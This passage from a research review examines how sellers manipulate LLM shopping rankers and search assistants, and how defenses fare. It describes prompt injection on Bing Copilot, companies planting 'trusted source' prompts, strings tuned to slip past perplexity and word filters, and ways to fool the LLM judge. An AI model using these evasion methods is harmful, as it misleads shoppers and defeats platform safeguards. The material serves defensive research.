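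Much of this protection appears to be accidental. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the terms. In about 31% of those cases it refused on safety grounds, and in the rest it treated the term as a statement rather than a query. Most of the systems also reword a query before searching. When Chen and colleagues entered the reworded queries into Google, 98.16% failed to bring up the spam page. Many of these pages seem to depend on one exact phrase, so any rewording removes them from the results. Rewording may also remove honest pages, but the main results include no comparable figure for them.

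Some results were also worse than the average. On Komo, a smaller commercial engine, 17% of the pages with semantic confusion were retrieved and about a quarter of those reached the final answer, or 4.5% of the total. Keyword stuffing never succeeded on any system in Chen and colleagues' tests. It did raise some listings in Yu and colleagues' tests, but those listings were already among the ten candidates and used terms that fit the product. Chen and colleagues' pages still had to be retrieved, and they were stuffed with trending terms unrelated to their content.

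LLM search engines also favoured well-known websites more than Google did. ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference helps against spam on obscure sites, but a manipulated listing in a large online shop benefits from the shop's well-known domain.

### Does text written for the model work better?

For a second experiment, Chen and colleagues built 450 blog sites that promoted different brands of the same type of product. They left 50 sites unaltered, used semantic confusion on another 50, and tested seven techniques aimed at LLM search on 50 sites each. One technique filled the page with the reworded queries that an engine was likely to generate. Another halved the average paragraph length, and a third added a level of subheadings. The researchers excluded prompt injection because others had already studied it.

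They asked each engine ten times for a product recommendation and restricted the search to their own domain. The models from OpenAI and Google refused to open the test pages, which left seven engines. One of these, Open WebUI, cited none of the sites in its final answers. For the other six, the table shows some of the techniques and each one's share of the cited sites. The sites were split into nine equal groups, so a group with no advantage would get about 11%.

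| Engine | Unaltered | Predicted queries added | Shorter paragraphs | Extra subheadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Komo | 2.4% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Khoj | 15.3% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 30.6% |
| Storm | 14.0% | 16.3% | 8.1% | 19.9% |
| Perplexica | 19.4% | 0% | 51.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 24.3% | 59.5% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that adding queries and shortening paragraphs double the rate of manipulation. In these final answers, pages with shorter paragraphs had at least twice the share that unaltered pages had on four of the six engines, and pages with added queries did on three. Semantic confusion, the most successful older technique in the first experiment, never had a share above 1.2%.

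The figures are shares of all citations, so they don't show how often any technique succeeded or how many citations each share represents. Perplexity's 37.5% probably represents about three citations, since all its shares are multiples of one eighth, as they would be if it had cited eight sites in total.

Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that manipulation aimed at the generating model succeeds where older spam is filtered out. The second experiment partly supports this, because semantic confusion did worse than the newer techniques under the same conditions. But the 99.78% from the first experiment is not a fair comparison, because those pages competed with the whole web, whereas the test sites competed only with each other. A blog with short paragraphs might also have disappeared at the retrieval step if the engines had searched the whole web.

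No platform would want to ban the most successful technique, shortening paragraphs, because it deceives nobody and often makes a page easier to read. Filling a page with predicted queries is closer to keyword stuffing, which Google and Microsoft already restrict, but a few well-placed questions and answers would look like a normal help page.

### What has changed on live assistants?

Nestaas and colleagues' camera tests on Bing Copilot provide earlier evidence from a live system. The queries in those tests named the researchers' own website, so the team also ran a test with a query that didn't. Their laboratory's main website and its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, both ranked in the top five for a search on the laboratory's name. The team added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that only that page was reliable.

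Nestaas and colleagues found that the footnote affected Bing Copilot, Perplexity and GPT-4o when asked about the laboratory. Bing Copilot and Perplexity often left out the main website, although it was the top result in conventional search. This makes it less likely that the camera results came only from the query's unusual wording. However, the laboratory test was a single case with no success rate, and the pages were not competing for a sale.

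Those systems have since changed. By February 2026, Microsoft had described filters for known injection patterns and methods for separating a user's instructions from outside content, and had said it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It is unclear how much effect a planted instruction would have in Copilot today, or whether Bing's ban on prompt injection has had any effect beyond that of these technical changes.

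Microsoft's report also documents real companies trying this kind of manipulation. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 legitimate companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies had placed the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the prompts came from free tools marketed as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

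These were links that a user had to click, not product listings, and Microsoft did not report how often they changed a recommendation. They are still relevant to deterrence, because Bing had prohibited prompt injection in web pages for about 19 months by then, and ordinary companies with reputations to protect were using a closely related method under their own names. The companies may not have known about the rule, may have thought it didn't apply to a button, or may have expected no consequences. They were easy to identify because each prompt named the company it was meant to promote. A platform could trace most manipulated listings in the same way.

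Ranking and spam-detection systems may prevent more manipulation than published rules do. In a report under the European Union's code on disinformation, Microsoft says Bing's ranking algorithms are its main defense against search manipulation. Google also updates its automated spam detection from time to time, most recently in August 2026 (Search Engine Roundtable, *September 2026 Google Webmaster Report*, 2026).

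None of these experiments or cases measures how a rule affects the number of sellers who manipulate their listings. Comparing Google's results before and after May 15, 2026 would not show this either, because Google says its enforcement stayed the same. A shop could find out by telling a random half of its sellers about a specific penalty, such as a 30-day suspension for testimonials in descriptions, and checking both groups' new listings with the same detector. If the warned sellers submitted fewer testimonials, the difference would show how much the announced penalty deterred them. The shop would also need to check whether the warned sellers had switched to invented statistics.

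## What happens when the attacker knows the defense?

Most of the attacks described so far were not adapted to the defenses they faced. CORE, for example, revises a text until the target ranks first, but nothing in it discourages the guided reasoning and attacks on rivals that SCI-Defense's judge looks for. A seller whose listing keeps dropping to the bottom has reason to find out why and rewrite it.

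An attack is adaptive if its designer knows about the defense and builds the attack to get past it. Let g(x) be the number of places a text x moves its product up the ranking, and let s(x) be the suspicion score the defense gives the text. The platform flags texts that score t or more.

fixed attack: choose the text with the highest g(x)

adaptive attack: choose the text with the highest g(x) among those with s(x) < t

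Suppose the hose's seller has three drafts and the filter flags any that score above 0.55. The first draft would gain nine places but scores 0.9, the second would gain five and scores 0.5, and the third would gain two and scores 0.2. A researcher who tests the filter with the first draft sees it flagged and records a residual gain of zero. A seller who knows the threshold submits the second draft and climbs five places. The filter reduced the seller's gain by four places, but the researcher would have recorded a reduction of nine.

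Tests with fixed attacks overstate how well a defense works against an attacker who knows it, because that attacker can use any text an uninformed attacker would have chosen and may find a better one. The size of the error depends on how many effective texts the defense lets through.

An attacker who can check drafts in advance can improve the odds of getting past a defense just by writing more of them, which a language model can do cheaply. SCI-Defense caught 97.5% of the reasoning attacks on Amazon listings. If each new draft had an independent 2.5% chance of passing, a seller who wrote 20 would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The drafts are probably not independent, since some products are harder to promote without being detected, and a draft that passes might not raise the product's rank.

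Keeping the defense secret helps only for a while. Yu and colleagues published their judging prompt, so an attacker could run a private copy of the judge. A platform that keeps its prompt secret still reveals its verdict whenever it demotes a listing. If it also tells sellers which persuasion device triggered the flag, as SCI-Defense allows, an attacker learns which part to tone down.

Nimase and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken detection defenses in other settings, and researchers have also used such attacks to break published defenses against prompt injection.

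### Strings tuned to look natural

Two methods for making optimized strings, StealthRank and Rank Anything First (RAF), already adapt to simple filters. In earlier comparisons, StealthRank's strings were the ones with a fluency term, and RAF's were the ones with a readability term.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, set out to evade both perplexity filters and word lists. Their program minimizes a weighted sum:

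total = λ1 × ranking loss + λ2 × fluency loss + λ3 × penalty for restricted words

The ranking loss falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its answer with the target. The fluency loss falls as the string's tokens become more probable under a language model. The penalty discourages words such as "recommend" and "top choice". The weights λ1, λ2 and λ3 set how much rank the attacker gives up to make the string look more innocent. The search starts from a fluent draft and adjusts it in 2,000 small steps, with some random variation to keep it from settling too early.

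Tang and colleagues changed the weights in a small test on coffee machines, with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker.

| Setting | Average rank | Perplexity | Samples with restricted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 1.2 | 72 | 6% |
| Ranking loss only | 1.6 | 60 | 62% |
| More weight on the word penalty | 1.8 | 115 | 15% |
| More weight on fluency | 1.1 | 59 | 88% |

The average ranks are too close together, and vary too much between trials, to show that disguise made the attack less effective. The conflict between the two filters is clearer. Fluent promotional text is full of restricted words, so more weight on fluency raised their share to 88%, while more weight on the word penalty made the strings less natural. An attacker can easily satisfy either filter alone but has to compromise when facing both, which supports running them together. The test is too small to settle the matter,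 and the heavier word penalty oddly left more restricted words than the balanced setting did.

RAF, the method in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, has no word penalty and weighs only rank against readability. It builds the string one token at a time and changes the balance at each position:

readability weight = β × (Hmax − H) / Hmax

H is the entropy of the language model's prediction for the next token, a measure of uncertainty. Hmax is the highest possible entropy, and β is a constant. After "stainless", the model gives "steel" a very high probability, so H is low and the program gives readability a high weight. After "ideal for", many words would fit, so the program can choose one that improves the rank without making the text look strange.

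In the RAF paper's test on coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B, RAF's targets had an average rank of 3.26, compared with about 5.5 expected without an attack. RAF's edited descriptions had a perplexity of 11, compared with 151 for descriptions containing Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings. StealthRank's targets averaged 7.34 in this test, worse than expected without an attack. But Tang and colleagues had reported an average of 1.46 for StealthRank with the same model on the collection that these coffee machines come from. In each paper, the new method clearly outperformed the earlier ones.

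Under GEO-Bench's shared procedure, StealthRank had a normalized rank gain of 0.031, about a quarter of a place in a list of ten, and a RAF of 0.026. The evidence doesn't support attributing these small gains to the effort to make its strings look natural. Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings, which make no such effort, gained only 0.013 on the one dataset where their method worked, and StealthRank's strings gained about 0.03 on the same products. Nimase and colleagues instead link the weakness of all three methods to the ranking prompt, which none of the attackers had seen. Measuring how much disguise reduces the rank gain would require tuning strings with and without the extra terms for disguise, on the prompt that the ranker actually uses.

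The disguise also only partly worked. GEO-Bench's word list caught about half of StealthRank's strings, and the Qwen judge, which the program had not tried to evade, caught all of them. RAF's strings passed more often, but they kept almost none of their gain after either filter.

### Why an AUROC of 0.92 gave a recall of 22%

Yu and colleagues' perplexity filter caught only 22% of StealthRank's strings, but it still separated them well from honest text, with an AUROC of 0.92. The test used 1,776 strings that Tang and colleagues released and 429 honest descriptions from the same product collection. The table shows what the filter would have caught at other thresholds, combining results across the six models used to make the strings.

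| How the threshold was set | Honest descriptions flagged | Strings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from the Amazon and web texts | 0.23% | 22% |
| For 1% false positives on this collection | 1% | 44% |
| For 5% false positives on this collection | 5% | 65% |

The borrowed threshold was too high for this collection, but that explains only part of the gap. Even a threshold chosen for these texts would have missed more than half of the strings at a 1% false positive rate, because a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at a strict threshold.

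The higher figures are uncertain as well. With 429 honest descriptions, a rate of 0.23% means one flagged description, and 1% means about four. The threshold that doubles the recall therefore depends on how strange a few descriptions are. Yu and colleagues also chose it on the same texts they used for the test, so they call it a diagnostic, not a result a platform could expect. A shop would need thousands of its own listings to set such a threshold reliably.

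Detection also depended on which model the attacker used. With its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the filter would have caught 54% of the strings made with Mistral-7B but only 23% of those made with Llama-3.1-8B.

A better-informed attacker could probably do more. StealthRank's fluency term adds up the ranking model's own predictions over the whole string, while SCI-Defense uses GPT-2's perplexity on the worst ten-token window. A string can be fairly fluent overall and still contain one very strange window. If the attacker penalized the worst GPT-2 window directly, the filter might catch fewer strings, although this stricter condition might also weaken the strings' effect on ranking. Nobody has run this test on product listings.

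### Attacks cut to an honest length

Yu and colleagues tested their length detector, which flags texts of more than 3,437 characters, against something closer to an informed attacker. They shortened the CORE attacks for 240 Amazon searches, one reasoning text and one review per search, so that the attacked listing was no longer than an honest one.

The researchers made three versions of the listing. The first kept about the original length and split the space equally between the seller's description and the attack. The second kept the equal split but used a length typical of the product category. The third used the category length and gave 90% of the space to the attack. They then ranked the products again with each version. The table shows how many targets reached the top three.

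| Version of the attack | No defense | Length detector | SCI-Defense, strict threshold | SCI-Defense, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 50.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Original length, half attack | 18.5% | 18.1% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| Category length, half attack | 19.0% | 19.0% | 18.5% | 14.2% |
| Category length, 90% attack | 17.5% | 17.5% | 15.2% | 5.4% |

The length detector did no better than chance on the shortened attacks and stopped almost none of them. The judge still distinguished most of them from honest text. SCI-Defense overall had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96, highest for the version that kept the most attack text. But at its strict threshold, it blocked only 25 of the 197 attacks that had lifted a target into the top three. The 172 that got through kept about a third of their original attack text on average. They still guided the reader toward the product, but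 their average narrative score of 0.54 was too low to be flagged.

The looser threshold of 0.45, which flags about twice as many honest texts, blocked 88 of the 197. It worked best on the version with 90% attack text, where the top-three success rate fell from 17.5% to 5.4%.

An informed seller would pick the most successful attack in the table for each defense. Against the judge with the strict threshold, that is the version at category length with half attack text, which succeeds 18.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for fixed attacks. The same version succeeds 19.0% of the time against the length detector, so once sellers can shorten their texts, the strict judge is hardly better than the length detector. With the looser threshold, the seller's best rate is 14.2%, which gives the judge a real advantage over the length detector.

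Using more of the space for attack text also doesn't help the seller. The version with 90% attack text did no better than the others when there was no defense, and the looser threshold caught it far more often. The seller's original description may help the rank in a way that attack text can't.

Both defenses caught few of the shortened attacks, but they still helped by forcing sellers to use weaker texts to avoid a flag. Without a defense, a seller could use the full text and reach the top three about half the time. The shortened texts that avoid a flag succeed less than 20% of the time. Recall on the shortened texts doesn't measure this benefit, so a platform should compare the best attack available without the defense to the best one available with it.

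The 18.5% figure is probably too low for a determined seller, because the researchers did not let CORE revise the shortened versions. A program that wrote for the limit from the start and checked each draft against the judge might produce a complete argument that stays below the threshold.

### How the attacker's effort changes the result

A defense can also look strong because a researcher stopped the attack too early. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retrieval model, which picks candidates from a large collection. They compared an ordinary version with one they had trained against crude edits, such as misspelled or swapped words. The attacker tried to edit an irrelevant web passage until it ranked first.

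The search kept several versions of the passage at each step, edited each one in several ways and continued with the best results. A small search kept 8 versions, tried 8 edits of each and stopped after 128 steps. A larger one kept 16 versions, tried 16 edits of each and ran for up to 512 steps, so it could test up to 131,072 candidates, 16 times as many as the small search.

| Model | Attack success, small search | Attack success, larger search |
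|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained against crude edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

With the small search, training seemed to stop almost nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about one in five with the larger search. Training still slowed the attacker, raising the average number of steps needed from 63 to 263, and the small search ended before many of the slowed attacks could succeed.

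The number of steps an attack needs is more informative than its success rate alone, because a platform can compare it with the number an attacker is able to run. If every step requires a query to a live shopping service that limits each account to 50 searches a day, a defense that quadruples the number of steps might discourage the attack. It would do little against someone who can run those steps on a private copy of a similar model.

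By this standard, the attackers in the product test beds put in modest effort. CORE revised its text at most five times in Yu and colleagues' experiments, and Nimase and colleagues' trial-and-error search used an average of 74 ranker responses per target. More effort would probably have made these attacks stronger, but effort alone is not enough. In GEO-Bench, StealthRank and RAF used about 430 and 400 GPU hours, compared with 300 for trial-and-error search, and gained far less because they were tuning for the wrong prompt.

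Tamber and colleagues' best result also looks less certain if the attacker knows the defense. Training against insertions nearly eliminated the advantage from adding an unrelated sentence, but they tested it with random sentences from web pages and Wikipedia and did not search for ones the trained model would reward. They did search for effective edits against the trained models in their word-editing attacks, which may be one reason those attacks remained so successful.

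An attacker can also do most of the work before the attack. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write sentences to promote web passages, inserted them in different places and recorded how each one changed the passage's rank. The LLM used these results to revise weak sentences. They then trained a model on the collected examples, rewarding it for preferring sentences that had raised the rank more. After training, the model writes an insertion in one attempt, without querying the ranker.

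Bigdeli and colleagues report that their text largely escaped detectors and spam filters and balanced rank and disguise better than the other methods they compared. Their tests used web passages, not product listings. If the approach works in shopping, a limit on queries would slow training but would not stop a seller who buys access to the finished model.

### When the judge is the target

A language-model judge reads the seller's text, as the ranker does, so a seller can also write text to influence the judge. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), Tamber and Lin tested LLMs that rate how relevant a passage is to a query. These judges often gave a relevant passage a perfect score even after the researchers added unrelated sentences. They also reacted inconsistently to the position and amount of added text, and toxic content generally did not make the attack less successful.

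Newer models can make the same mistake. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort rated a passage about a heart condition as perfectly relevant, even though the passage began with an unrelated violent command. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

Unlike a judge that looks for manipulation, a relevance judge isn't told to search for tampering, and it may reasonably decide that a passage answers the query despite an extra sentence. These results show that LLM judges can overlook inserted text, but they don't measure how easily someone could fool the judge in SCI-Defense. Tamber and Lin also trained classifiers to detect inserted content, which showed promise but performed inconsistently on unfamiliar topics and writing styles.

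A seller could try to get past a manipulation judge by using subtler persuasion or by including a command addressed to the judge. SCI-Defense mostly missed the gentle blends, although GPT-4o mini wrote those without feedback from the judge. Its prompt places the listing directly after the scoring instructions and doesn't tell the judge to ignore commands inside it. The program also treats a missing or invalid score as 0, the least suspicious value, so a listing that disrupts the judge's answer is more likely to pass. A safer program would hold such a listing back and score it again.

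Yu and colleagues leave a full adaptive test of SCI-Defense to future work. CORE could provide most of what such a test needs, because it already revises a text in response to the ranking. Researchers would also have to give it the judge's five scores and let it keep revising until the target ranked first without being flagged.

The table lists the best-informed attackers that each defense has faced in the studies described so far.

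| Defense | Did the attacker adapt to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Partly: strings tuned for general fluency | 22% caught at a borrowed threshold |
| Promotional word list | Partly: StealthRank avoided similar words, and trial-and-error search avoided six | 54% and 44% flagged |
| Length limit | Yes, but software only cut existing attacks | Few flagged, but top-three success fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19% |
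| Judge with five persuasion devices | Partly: shortened attacks and gentle blends, without feedback from the judge | 15% to 19% of shortened attacks reached the top three at the strict threshold |
| Yes-or-no judge | No | Unknown |
| Paraphrasing or truncating every listing | No | Unknown |
| Removing hidden page code (web pages) | Partly: stronger instructions, not clearly aimed at the cleaner | Models followed 15.8%, compared with 28.9% without cleaning |
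| Ranking from structured fields only | No test with an LLM ranker | Unknown |
| Training against word edits (web passages) | Yes: the attacker searched against the trained model | Attacks took more steps, but most succeeded |
| Training against insertions (web passages) | No: random sentences | Very few succeeded against the cross-encoder |
| GEO Defender (web documents) | No: rewriting methods that were new to it, but not designed to evade it | Substantial protection |

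## What do the defenses cost honest sellers and the platform?

A platform can catch more adapted attacks by lowering its thresholds, but this harms some honest sellers because a detector may demote their listings by mistake. Rewriting or shortening every text can also lower an honest listing's rank, even when nobody suspects its seller. Making a description clearer may no longer improve a listing's rank. The platform pays for extra computing and for handling complaints.

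### Demoted or displaced

Yu and colleagues measured the harm to honest sellers on the same 120 Amazon searches they had used to test paraphrasing and truncation against attacks. These searches contained 1,078 honest listings besides the targets.

| | Paraphrasing | Truncation to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 4.0% (43) | 4.5% (48) | 0.6% (6) |
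| Average change in an honest listing's rank | 0.68 places | 0.82 places | 0.14 places |

The percentages in the middle row understate the risk for a listing near the top, because most of the 1,078 listings did not start in the top three. The 120 searches have 360 top-three places, and the targets held few of them, so roughly 350 honest listings started there. Paraphrasing pushed about 12% of these listings out of the top three, truncation about 14%, and the detector just under 2%.

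The defenses also distribute the harm differently. Paraphrasing and truncation shift many listings a little, and when one honest listing drops out of the top three, another usually takes its place. The detector flags few honest listings, but it sends those, about 17, to the bottom. If those 17 had started at random positions, they would have fallen four or five places on average and the listings below them would have moved up by one, enough to account for the whole average change of 0.14. A wrongly flagged seller is also likely to be demoted in search after search, since the listing's text stays the same.

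Some of the displacement under paraphrasing and truncation may be noise. Bito, Ren and He (2026) point out in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that the arbitrary order in which a ranker receives candidates can change its scores and rankings. Changing the text of all ten listings could also reorder closely matched products. Researchers could measure this noise by paraphrasing the listings twice and counting how many leave the top three between the two versions. SCI-Defense avoids the problem because it keeps the original ranking and moves only the flagged listings.

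### Did the displaced listings deserve their places?

A supporter of paraphrasing could argue that some of the 43 displaced listings had ranked high only because of their wording. If lively copy had put a mediocre hose above a better one, paraphrasing it neutrally would correct the ranking, even though the seller had done nothing wrong.

Wording can change a product's rank even when the facts in its listing stay the same. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) collected 13,746 detailed shopping requests and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, GPT-4.1 rewrote one listing in a given style while preserving its facts, and five models ranked the ten products before and after the rewrite. Rewriting the listing as an advertisement lowered its rank by 1.2 to 2.3 places on average, depending on the ranking model.

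In E-GEO, a confident tone lowered products' ranks by 0.1 to 1.4 places, although a more authoritative tone had raised them with every LLM ranker that Nimase and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that Bagga and colleagues instructed their rankers to move manipulative descriptions down and to list questionable products. They also used newer rankers and much longer shopping requests. Writing like an advertiser may therefore raise an honest seller's rank on one platform and lower it on another.

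These results support the premise that wording affects rank, but they don't show that neutral text puts better products first. Removing wording can also remove information. Listings that GPT-4.1 reduced to one sentence fell by 0.5 to 1.9 places. In that test the nine rivals kept their full text, so the loss would be smaller if the platform shortened everyone's. But a cut at 500 characters discards more than half of the median honest text in Yu and colleagues' data, which has 1,240. Such a cut would hurt a hose seller who lists the compatible engines at the end more than one who lists them first.

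People could settle this by comparing each displaced listing with its replacement and judging which suits the search better. An easier check would use the persuasion scores that SCI-Defense already assigns. If the 43 displaced listings scored no higher than other honest listings, persuasive wording probably hadn't raised their ranking.

### When honest improvement stops paying

In Yu and colleagues' tests, 44 legitimate rewrites had reached the top three. Paraphrasing pushed out 30 of them and truncation pushed out 25, although some had probably ranked that high by chance. The detector removed none, as expected from its 1.7% flag rate on such text.

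The E-GEO results roughly show what a seller can gain from better presentation. When GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote listings after a one-sentence request to optimize them, the listings rose by just under 0.6 places on average across the five rankers. With the same request, GPT-4o mini's rewrites fell by 0.4 places. A competent honest seller would therefore lose about half a place in a list of ten if a defense cancelled every advantage of presentation. New facts, such as a longer list of compatible engines, should still help a listing after a faithful paraphrase, but after truncation they help only if they appear early.

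An instruction to the ranker can preserve more of the incentive to write well. On 200 of the E-GEO requests, Bagga and colleagues tested descriptions full of extreme superlatives and guarantees. All five rankers flagged every description as questionable, and the products fell sharply in the rankings. The researchers then used an automated search to revise the instructions for rewriting descriptions, aiming to improve rank while avoiding these flags. By the end, each ranker flagged fewer than 8% of the texts, and the products ranked slightly higher than with their original descriptions. The revised instructions asked for a neutral, trustworthy tone and careful statements of fact.

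Under this defense, sellers did best by writing soberly, which is close to what a platform would want. But it hurts sellers whose facts are correct but whose style resembles advertising. Warnings can also make a model more cautious about all sources, including honest ones. In Li and colleagues' test, a warning led GPT-5.5 to use a fifth fewer honest web sources.

### What a 1.2% error rate means for a large shop

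Even with SCI-Defense's false-positive rate of 1.2%, many of the listings it flags can be honest, because honest listings far outnumber manipulated ones in most shops. The share of manipulated listings is unknown, so the following calculation assumes two different shares. It also assumes a shop with 1 million listings and a detector that catches 93% of the manipulated ones, the average for CORE's reasoning and review attacks.

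| Assumed share of manipulated listings | Manipulated listings flagged | Honest listings flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,300 | 11,880 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 930 | 11,988 | 7% |

Correct flags outnumber false ones only if more than about 1.3% of listings are manipulated, and that threshold applies only when sellers use the kind of text the detector recognizes. If 1% of listings instead contained invented statistics, which SCI-Defense flagged in only 2.7% of cases, the shop would get 270 correct flags and the same 11,880 false ones.

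The looser threshold, which helped against shortened attacks, catches about 97% of CORE attacks and flags 2.5% of honest texts. If 1% of listings were manipulated, it would catch about 400 more manipulated listings than the stricter threshold and flag about 12,900 more honest ones. The shop would demote more than 30 additional honest sellers for each additional manipulator it caught.

For a single search with nine honest candidates, the chance of at least one false flag is

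1 − (1 − 0.012)⁹ ≈ 0.10

if the errors are independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, because products in one category tend to have similar descriptions. Errors would then affect fewer searches but hit several listings at once. Many false flags also do little damage, since the listing was already far down. The six listings that SCI-Defense pushed out of the top three affected at most 5% of the 120 searches.

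### Why each catalogue needs its own threshold

The calculation assumes a constant false-positive rate of 1.2% across the shop, but a rate measured on one set of listings may not hold on another. Nimase and colleagues set a 5% threshold for their Qwen judge in three ways and recorded the share of original descriptions it flagged in each dataset.

| Data used to set the threshold | Ragroll | STSData | RewriteToRank | LLM Rank Optimizer | C-SEO Bench |
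|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 729 descriptions pooled | 0.3% | 36.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| All five datasets, weighted equally | 0% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| The other four datasets | 0% | 43.3% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 0% |

STSData has only 30 products in three lists, so its 43.3% represents 13 descriptions and is a rough estimate. But the problem is general. The judge gives very low scores to product descriptions from Ragroll, which supplies more than half of the 729. When the researchers pooled the data, these scores allowed a threshold so low that it flagged more than a third of STSData.

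Weighting the datasets equally kept the average false-positive rate within 5%, but the judge still wrongly flagged a sixth of STSData and none of Ragroll. A shop with the same average could be demoting a sixth of the honest sellers in one department, and it would notice only if it checked each department separately.

Separate thresholds need a lot of data. A 1% false-positive rate is one listing in a sample of 100 honest listings and ten in a sample of 1,000. Even with 1,000, chance alone would typically move that number between about 4 and 16. Someone also has to confirm that the listings in the sample are honest. If some are manipulated and have very high scores, they use up the permitted 1%, and the shop sets the threshold too high to catch milder manipulation.

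### Which honest sellers are most exposed?

The wording of a judge's prompt largely determines which honest sellers risk being wrongly flagged. In SCI-Defense, more than half of the false flags came from the authority score, which rises when a listing cites many certifications and endorsements. Sellers of electrical goods, safety equipment and children's products often have several genuine certifications to report, so they probably face a higher risk than sellers of paper notebooks.

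Dropping the authority score would reduce false flags in the million-listing example from 11,880 to about 4,950 without missing more CORE attacks. But the platform would probably catch fewer invented certifications, so it might do better to move certifications into verified fields and exclude them from the text the judge reads.

Other honest sellers make claims that resemble the prompt's examples of manipulation. For instance, a popular brand might truthfully say that 10,000 customers chose its product. Word and pattern filters put a wider range of honest sellers at risk, since some filters flagged up to a fifth of honest texts because of ordinary words.

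Small businesses may suffer more from each false flag, even if they aren't wrongly flagged more often. A well-known brand can pay someone to rewrite a flagged listing, and shoppers can still search for the brand by name, whereas a new seller may depend on ranking well in general searches. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, warns that a very strict filter against promotion may penalize small publishers that describe their products legitimately. A permissive filter favours whoever can produce the most content. The survey recommends judging a defense by its effects on competition and source variety as well as by its false positives. A platform could do this by comparing false-positive rates for new and established sellers.

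### Computing cost

Paraphrasing and SCI-Defense each need ten extra model calls to rank ten listings, and truncation needs none. The calls can run at the same time, so the shopper doesn't have to wait ten times as long. Paraphrasing probably costs more per call, because the model has to write out a whole listing, while SCI-Defense's judge returns only five numbers. Its perplexity and relevance checks run locally and add very little.

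A platform can save most of this cost by processing each listing when the seller uploads it. Suppose a shop has 1 million listings and handles 1 million searches a day. Processing ten candidates for every search takes 10 million calls a day, whereas processing every listing once takes 1 million calls in total, plus one for each later edit. This works well for paraphrasing but less well for SCI-Defense's judge, which also receives the names of the competing products, and these change with each search. A shop could store a general score for each listing and run the full check only on listings with scores close to the threshold.

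In Nimase and colleagues' study, scoring texts with the judge, the perplexity model and the cross-encoder took less than 20 of about 2,000 GPU hours. Ranking with three open models took about 900, partly because each model ranked every list in ten different orders. Repeating the ranking this way uses a lot of compute on a live service, because the ranker has to read all the listings again each time. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) identifies the same problem and avoids it by changing the model's internal computation so that the order of the candidates no longer matters, which a platform can't do if it rents a closed commercial model.

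### Notice and appeal

Computing probably costs the platform less than dealing fairly with the sellers a detector flags. Yu and colleagues aim to link every demotion to a specific listing and a reason, so that the platform can notify the seller and the seller can appeal. They also recommend human review of flags. In the million-listing example with 1% manipulation, staff would have to review 21,180 flags. At an assumed five minutes each, that would take about 1,765 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and more than half of the reviews would clear the seller. If only 0.1% of listings were manipulated, staff would spend nearly 1,100 hours to confirm 930 cases.

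A useful notice must identify what the seller should change, but SCI-Defense's five scores don't show which sentence caused the flag. A seller with a high authority score might have to guess whether the problem is a safety certificate or a quotation from a satisfied mechanic. The platform could have the judge quote the passage behind its highest score, but staff would need to check that the passage explains the flag.

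The standard for an appeal also has to fit the accusation. A seller flagged for persuasive style may not be able to clear the listing by proving that every claim is true, so the platform has to decide in advance whether to allow truthful but forceful copy. If it does, evidence such as a certificate number or a test report should be enough to restore the listing. Otherwise, the platform should state in the notice that the problem is style.

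When a seller appeals, a person who can check outside evidence is better placed to correct the judge's mistake than the same judge, which would usually repeat it. Rewording the judge's prompt would make the outcome of a borderline case depend on which wording the platform happens to use.

Paraphrasing and truncation don't flag individual sellers, so a seller can be hurt by a bad paraphrase or a badly placed cut and have no flag to appeal. A published 500-character limit at least lets sellers put the important facts first. For paraphrasing, the platform could show each seller the version the ranker receives and let them report missing or incorrect facts. An attacker could use this preview to find claims that survive paraphrasing, so the platform might accept corrections only to facts it can verify.

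A demoted listing also loses sales for as long as the review lasts. A platform could rank a flagged listing from a neutral paraphrase until someone reviews it, instead of moving it straight to the bottom. A wrongly flagged seller would then probably lose about one place during the review. The platform would need to paraphrase only the small share of listings that the detector flags. However, manipulators would also face a milder penalty until the review ended.
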